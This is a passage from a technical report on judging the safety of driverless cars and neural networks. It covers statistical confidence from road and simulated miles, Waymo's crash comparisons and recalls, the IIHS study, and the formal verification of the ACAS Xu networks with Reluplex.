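Their solution is to have the main system do the difficult work and the monitor check it. To continue straight ahead, the main system must submit a set of laser readings that show a clear path. The sensor signs each reading so that the main system cannot fake it. The main system can leave out readings from snowflakes, and the monitor only has to check that the remaining readings are dense enough to rule out an obstacle. Jackson and colleagues built a version for a race car and formally verified the check on laser data. This could justify some prior confidence that a car will not hit objects already in its path. It would not cover a child about to run into the road, and it still relies on the sensors and brakes.

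Someone has to turn such evidence into a number. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend structured interviews with experts, which US nuclear risk studies have used. They accept that the evidence may not point to a single correct value, and advise repeating the calculation with every value the assessor could defend. In Zhao's example, just lowering the value from 90% to 80% doubles the miles needed.

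### What a coarse failure record hides

Salako and Muhammad also examine what happens when failure records lack detail. They consider a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed.

As in Zhao's example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a strict goal, here 1.09 failures per 10 billion decisions. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it matters a great deal.

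Suppose the assessor learns from the log that the failure was a missed danger, and the only other evidence is that the monitor's total failure rate cannot be zero. A good monitor could have a nonzero failure rate even if all its rare failures were needless interventions. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on such a monitor. Since it could never miss a danger, the observed failure rules it out, and the assessor's confidence falls to zero. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays at zero, so no number of later successes can restore it.

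The assessor can avoid this with evidence that even good monitors occasionally fail in both ways. Confidence can then recover after a failure, but slowly. In one case, a monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions would need about 10 trillion more to restore 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor would calculate if the log did not record the type of failure.

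Throwing away information can therefore make a system look safer, even under a method designed to be cautious. As a remedy, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows and using the lowest resulting confidence.

The permanent loss of confidence comes from the worst-case prior, not from observing real monitors. An engineer who investigated the failure might find good reasons to reject that prior. The example also concerns one component's decisions, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert these into crashes per mile. Even so, the example gives developers a reason to record what kind of failure occurred.

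If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it is not always easy to establish whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Someone has to work this out, usually by simulating what would have happened without the braking.

Long runs of success can also mislead if the decisions are not independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, a growing record without failures at first raised the assessor's confidence but later lowered it, eventually to zero. A very long run may only mean that the monitor has been working in easy conditions that have not yet changed.

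### When the software changes

All the calculations so far assume that the car stays the same during the test. But developers update the software often, and Jackson and colleagues point out that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles, which tested a different program. If developers retrain a network to fix one error, weights throughout it change, and it may start to mishandle situations it used to handle correctly.

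Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a car kills someone during a test, the developer will have to redesign it, which may make the record of that death obsolete too. To test one version for 275 million miles, a developer would have to leave known faults unfixed for years.

An assessor can keep some of the old evidence by arguing that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much this helps when the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, again with 90% prior confidence that it met its goal. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death, which would take RAND's fleet more than ten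 months. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the old version's 69 million.

The two versions start with different evidence, which explains why the last figure looks paradoxical. The old version had a 90% chance of meeting a very strict goal, while the assessor knows only how the new one compares with the old one. In the least favourable case, the old version was almost perfect and the update made the car slightly more dangerous than a human driver. More miles on the old version cannot rule this out, and a very long clean record makes it more plausible. The same calculation applies if the company moves an unchanged car to a second city where conditions are probably, but not certainly, no more dangerous.

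Developers could also cite a decline in disengagements, the occasions when a test car's safety driver takes over, from one version to the next. The 2019 study fitted reliability growth models, like those that Butler and Finelli examined for flight software, to 51 months of disengagement records from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Zhao and colleagues found the models' forecasts useful for planning tests but warned against using them as evidence of safety. As a car improves, its safety driver may trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements can fall partly because the driver misses errors. A company that regulators judge by disengagements also has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

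Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method, and proposed pilot projects before wide release, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Later work by Bishop and others, which Salako and Muhammad describe, quantifies this idea. A company starts with a few cars and calculates how likely they are to run without failure for a limited period ahead. As the record grows, the company adds cars and extends the period. This keeps the early risk small, but people on public roads still bear it.

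### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most miles of ordinary driving contain nothing that could reveal a serious weakness. Accelerated testing raises the share of dangerous situations and then corrects for how rare they are, using a method called importance sampling. If P(x) is how often situation x occurs in real driving and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, then:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ P(x)/Q(x)

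Here n is the number of tests, and the sum runs over the tests that end in a crash. DeepEST corrects its estimates for stored images in a similar way.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is one in a million encounters. Random testing would take about 5 million encounters to produce five crashes. If the tester makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, 1,000 encounters will produce about five crashes. Each crash is then given a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000, to correct for the added cut-ins, and the estimated crash rate is again one in a million.

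Like Wiesbrock's weighted estimates, the result depends on accurate frequencies and a complete list of situations. It is also sensitive to a single unexpected crash. A crash in one of the 500 ordinary encounters would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from one in a million to about one in 500. The crash might reveal a common fault or be a freak event, and the tester would need many more ordinary encounters to find out which.

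### The University of Michigan's test of Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used accelerated testing as part of a trial of Autoware, an open-source system for driverless cars. The researchers treated Autoware as a black box, as an outside examiner would have to, and tested it in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

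The first part resembled a driving test and covered 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian. For each skill, the researchers generated between 33 and 99 cases at several levels of difficulty. To set the levels for a car cutting in, for example, they took 11,701 real cut-ins and compared how hard the car would have to brake with how hard human drivers had braked. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill.

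Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It handled cut-ins, traffic lights and pedestrians at crossings, often by driving very cautiously. It hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of runs, and it collided in 71% of runs when an oncoming car strayed into its lane. It also failed unprotected left turns, although it collided in fewer than 3% of those runs, so a fail can reflect very different collision rates. A pass is not strong evidence of safety either. Even if the 36 cut-in cases had been a random sample, getting through all of them without a crash would only support the claim that Autoware crashes in fewer than about 8% of such cases.

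In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic, where other cars made dangerous moves more often than real drivers do. After reweighting the results to correct for this, the researchers estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. They also found faults that fixed scenarios might have missed. In one small roundabout, a car entering at a particular position made Autoware replan its route and then get stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

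To check the simulator, the researchers measured how often its simulated human drivers crashed. They crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of real data, and the types of crash were similar. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic overall, but it doesn't show how real drivers would respond to an unusually hesitant driverless car.

The trial also did not test the networks that interpret camera and laser data. The researchers gave Autoware the true position of every object and tested only its decisions. With real sensors, Autoware would probably have crashed more often.

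The estimate is convincing partly because Autoware crashed so often, about once every 330 miles. Even ordinary simulated driving would have revealed the problem within a few thousand miles. A car as safe as a human driver would crash only about once every 330,000 miles, and the trial does not show how precise the reweighted estimate would be for such a car.

The group also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on the real track, where it passed all ten cases in two of the skills that Autoware had failed in simulation. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the method works with real cars, and ten cases are too few to show more than that.

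### When to trust a simulator

Simulation largely removes the difficulty of driving enough miles. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times RAND's 275 million, but had driven only about 20 million on real roads. If simulated miles counted as much as real ones, the first of RAND's questions would have been easy to answer. As Littlewood and Strigini said of flight software, once enough tests can be run, the main source of doubt becomes the test equipment.

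*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026) describes ISO/PAS 34506, which gives developers and regulators a common method for judging simulators. The method covers how well a simulator performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. New United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests, and to show that their test environments are credible. Manufacturers can use the standard to help show this, but they must still meet the rules' own requirements. Wayve, a driverless-car developer that contributed to the standard, hopes later versions will cover newer simulation methods.

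It makes sense to judge what a simulator is used for separately from the simulator. The Michigan simulator may be good enough to compare how two systems behave at a roundabout, but in that trial it could not show whether either would notice a pedestrian in the dark. Developers can check a simulator against real driving for common events such as lane changes and hard braking. But to check directly that it predicts the right number of deaths for a new car, they would need the hundreds of millions of real miles that the simulator was meant to replace.

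## Waymo's crash record and its recalls

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and several other cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven enough to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, but deaths are too rare for a firm comparison of death rates. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo recalled its software three times over mistakes that barely affected its crash statistics.

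### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo publishes its crash counts beside an estimate of how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These are the figures to June 2026, with the first three pairs of counts worked out from the published percentages and differences:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
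| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |

These reductions have been stable. In an earlier update, at about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Even the difference in the most serious crashes is too large to be explained by chance, since a 95% interval around a count of three reaches only about nine, far below the benchmark of 58. The count could rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police grade the injury that way in their report, and lists the severity as unknown until it has the report. But double the count would still be 90% below the benchmark.

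The human crash rate is harder to estimate. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from state records for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but comparing it with the human rate of crashes per mile would make its rate look twice as high.

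Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 in the centre, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so their average is 3.5. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 6.5. This adjustment is like weighting test results by the operational profile.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes. US government researchers estimate that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes accordingly. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

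The mileage records are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that newer cars explain little of the gap. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

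Waymo counts a crash only if its car hit something or was hit. Police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the rule treats Waymo and human drivers equally, but it can hide a danger specific to driverless cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo car that entered a San Francisco freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Apparently nothing touched the Waymo car, so the crash would not count even if it had happened on an ordinary street.

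### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study started from the crash reports that US law requires companies to file for their automated vehicles. It is independent of Waymo's analysis but relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

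The reports for July 2021 to December 2024 contained 1,692 records from all companies, but many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded those that happened off public roads, were not crashes, occurred while a person was driving, or, in two cases, had no usable description. This left 736.

Most of these were minor collisions that a human driver would never report to the police. So the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company branding on the car. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups to be cautious. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

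Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

That interval accounts for chance but not for the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, which matters more. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 reported crashes in the sample. Counting all of them would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate, while counting only the definite "yes" cases would put it 88% below. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if the researchers had been wrong to exclude about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

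Across all companies, the reports mention the police in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rejected ones. Applying these shares to Waymo as a rough check gives about 83 crashes that involved the police, a rate 59% below the human one. The conclusion that Waymo crashed less often therefore seems to hold, even if 68% is not exact.

The results varied widely between cities:

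| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is very imprecise because it is based on only two crashes. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

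The two studies used very different benchmarks for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, who had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match, because its cars mostly drove in the dense city, where people crash more often. Even against Teoh and colleagues' lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes.

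Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. This accounts for part of the reduction in injuries, since those cars had nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by about as much.

### What the record shows about deaths

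Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated vehicles in the reports for 2021 to 2024. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026), a Texas injury lawyer, counts three involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026 and says their causes remain unproven. His count is not official. According to the website Humanoid Liability, a man died in one of the known cases, in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo car.

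The IIHS data provides a suitable human rate for comparison. In the areas it covers, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's vehicles were in three, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's crash count also covers two more months than its mileage, which slightly overstates its crash rate.

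The Poisson limits from the previous section show how much depends on which crashes count:

| Fatal crashes counted | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

The record would show that Waymo's rate is below the human rate of 2.2 if it included no more than one fatal crash, but not if it included two or three. Three would be few enough if Waymo reached about 352 million miles without another fatal crash. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total in roughly five months. But deciding when to stop counting after seeing the number of crashes makes the result weaker than it looks.

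Leaving out crashes that were plainly someone else's fault, such as the one with the speeding Tesla, would probably exclude most of Waymo's serious crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in another 24 someone ran into it from a different direction. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they studied.

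However, the human rate also includes blameless drivers. Suppose Waymo caused none of its fatal crashes, and half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were also blameless. The rate of fatal crashes caused by human drivers would then be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the upper limit on Waymo's rate if none of its crashes were counted. Excluding blameless crashes on both sides would therefore leave the comparison about as inconclusive as before. Waymo avoids the problem by counting every crash regardless of fault, which it regards as a legal question.

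The comparison also depends on the type of road. RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covered all US roads, whereas the 2.2 is for vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. At RAND's rate, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which would make Waymo look no better than average. The city figure is the fairer comparison for now, but it will become less fair as Waymo drives more on freeways.

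The 271.3 million miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Waymo defends combining them as standard practice in road-safety research and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Dividing the record by version would leave too little data on each. At Waymo's recent pace, a version in use for three months would cover about 50 million miles. Even if it had no fatal crashes, those miles could rule out only fatal-crash rates above 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

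Serious injuries provide better evidence than deaths at this stage. A fleet with about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58 probably also has fewer fatal ones, particularly since its cars don't speed and can't be driven drunk. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the same conclusion, but Waymo ran the study itself, and reconstructions of human drivers' crashes can't reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

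### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on while children could still be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The software had long included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if the car were blocking the bus and needed to move.

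Testing the two features separately could easily have missed this problem, which came from how they worked together. A test would have needed a stopped bus and a wait long enough for the car's decision to change. The previous release had apparently handled the same situation correctly, so its record did not reveal the problem.

Waymo found the first known case of its cars driving around a stopped school bus, on 22 September, through its own monitoring of cars on the road. Journalists and schools found others. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin counted 19 violations, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. None of the cases covered by the recall led to a collision, so they did not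 raise Waymo's crash rate.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced the recall in December. It considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from the Texas authorities to stop operating in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes one in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally. The software fix could not have prevented Waymo's violation, because the remote assistant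 made the mistake.

In November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had come after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

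### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down but did not stop, and the flood swept it into a creek. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop for water they had recognised as possibly too deep. A test of whether the cars could detect floodwater would not have revealed this defect, because the car detected the water but responded to it wrongly.

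The recall covered 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before anything exposed it. Deep water on a fast road is rare in most places, but Waymo encountered it after expanding into southern cities prone to flash floods, a form of distribution shift. The San Antonio incident did not change the averages in Waymo's crash comparison, because nobody was hurt and San Antonio is not among the five cities compared.

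Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The restriction narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how a car behaves when it reaches a flood. In its filing of 6 May, Waymo said it was still developing a permanent fix.

A month after the San Antonio incident, Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that one stalled with water almost up to its headlights, and another took a journalist through several flooded streets before leaving her stranded. Waymo then suspended service in six cities. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo paused its service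 there too. The recall concerned only faster roads, so these incidents may not all involve the same defect, but they show that restrictions based on weather forecasts and maps were not enough to keep the cars out of floods.

### Entering closed freeway lanes

The third recall concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety staff began reviewing these events the next day. They restricted freeway driving until they had added measures to make the cars more aware of closures.

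Less than a month after those measures took effect, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have treated avoiding other hazards as more important. Better information about planned closures would not solve either problem.

Waymo's crash averages compare driving on surface streets only, so they could not have given any warning of the construction-zone failures. The dates also show that failures in a fleet are not independent, since 12 of the 13 cars entered construction zones on just two days. Cars running the same software are likely to keep misreading the same set of cones until someone intervenes, while one human driver may not repeat another's mistake.

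Waymo stopped its freeway service again and decided on a recall on 8 June. New software improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June, but it is unclear whether it solved the problem. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents. Those incidents may not have involved construction zones, and Focal News is a small local outlet.

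### How Waymo approves a new version

According to Waymo's published account of how it decides whether a version is ready, staff break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and check the evidence for each new combination of software and hardware. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company operates the service. The overall goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo does not use its crash comparison to make this decision. It explains how it reached the decision in a safety case and says that a separate analysis examines whether the process is appropriate.

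Waymo tests its software in simulated conflicts against a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo can't use such a driver as a benchmark for crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

Most of this is a prescribed process, with a comparison added for collision avoidance. Waymo's public summary lists the kinds of evidence but not the thresholds for passing, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly a release passed, or whether the August 2025 version met every criterion while driving past school buses. Waymo argues that its low crash rate confirms that the process works and should give similar results in new areas. The record supports this argument for injury crashes on city streets, but the flood and freeway recalls are reasons for more caution about applying it to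 new conditions.

After a release, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews events and can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent software change. The company's Safety Board decides on recalls. The groups acted quickly after the San Antonio flood, but in the school bus case, 38 days passed between the first known event and the decision to issue a fix.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long criticised using averages as the main measure of safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the legal scholar William Widen argued that a driverless car must also obey the law and recognise for itself when it has left the conditions it can handle. Waymo's cars failed the first requirement in the school-bus cases and the second in the floods. Waymo responds to calls for delay by arguing, citing RAND modelling, that waiting for perfect technology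 would lead to more deaths. Whether being safer than human drivers is enough is partly a legal question, but a low crash rate is no reason to leave a known defect in place.

IIHS is more positive about Waymo's record but more worried about who can check it. Its president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only driverless operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Crash descriptions are often vague or partly blacked out, and reading them one by one will become impractical as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month for each location, with one main record per crash and the injury scale that police already use. These changes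 would make it much easier to check Waymo's averages and compare its rivals, but they would not have revealed the school-bus defect, because those cars did not crash.

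## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and mathematical proof

Waymo's recalls concerned situations that testing before release had missed. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, so it cannot miss a situation within that range. Researchers have often tried it on neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. These networks are well suited to proof because they are small, take only a few numbers as input, and perform a task that engineers can partly specify.

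### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's developers first stored its decisions in a table, which they calculated by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's decisions in less than 3 MB.

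The system uses seven quantities. Five describe the encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory. The researchers used nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the five encounter quantities as inputs.

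Each network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 hidden units in six layers.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a system had no failures in that many, and the simulated encounters resembled real ones, the zero-failure bound would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 500,000 encounters. But the networks accept any value between the tested ones, and they could give a wrong advisory for an untested value.

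### How a verifier searches every case

Each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies a rule called ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is active if it passes z on unchanged and inactive if it outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method, can then determine whether any input in a given range breaks a linear condition on the output. A verifier checks every combination of active and inactive units for such an input. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample that refutes the property. If no combination contains one, the verifier has proved the property.

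Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input, x, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so from these ranges alone the sum could be as high as 2. To get an exact answer, the verifier splits the problem into cases:

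| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x from 0 to 1 | y = x, at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x from −1 to 0 | y = −x, at most 1 |
| Active | Active | x = 0 only | y = 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 only | y = 0 |

In none of these cases is y above 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Now suppose the engineer wants y to be at least 0.001. In the first case, the verifier finds a counterexample such as x = 0.0005. Only 0.1% of the inputs break this property, so 1,000 random tests would miss all of them about 37% of the time.

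Two units give four cases, and 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Their tool, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice. It calculates the range of values that can reach each unit, and if that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, it considers only one case for that unit. Otherwise, it delays splitting the unit into two cases. While it looks for a solution, it lets the unit temporarily break the ReLU rule, then tries to repair it, and splits it only after five repairs. Often, once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the ranges determined the case for all the others.

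### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on up to 45:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Ran out of time | Computing time for settled checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
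| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 hours |
| 5–10. Six other properties, each for one network | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

Almost all the refutations concerned property 2. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the property had been too strict. The remaining refutation exposed a real discrepancy between a network's advisory and the original table, which simulations had already shown. The plan was to retrain the network, which would mean repeating every proof about it.

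A proof covers only the range of inputs in its statement, which can be narrow. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. These conditions cover about one 40-millionth of the input space by volume. At those speeds, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. Even if the unmanned aircraft began a strong turn immediately, it would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof therefore rules out a false all-clear at the last moment, but it doesn't show that the system would have ordered a turn early enough.

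### Proofs around individual images

An image network's task has no exact definition to prove, so researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness. It is a response to adversarial examples, whose misleading alterations are often too small for a person to notice. A network is locally robust at an input x, for changes of up to δ, if:

label(x′) = label(x) whenever ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

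The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. For an image, the condition means that the classification stays the same even if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, in any combination.

Katz and colleagues tested this property on one ACAS Xu network, at five points and with five limits on the size of the change. At one point, Reluplex found a counterexample for changes of up to 0.05 but proved there was none for changes of up to 0.025. Larger limits took much longer to check. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

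*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest between verification tools and includes results for networks trained specifically to be robust. One of them classified 83.5% of 10,000 small test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier also proved that the answer stayed correct if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. Another 6.6% of the checks had no result after 1,000 seconds, so the share of images with this robustness could be a little higher. In this case, training a network of the same design to withstand larger changes, of up to 8/255, considerably reduced its accuracy. That network classified 57.2% of the images correctly, with a proof for 35.5%.

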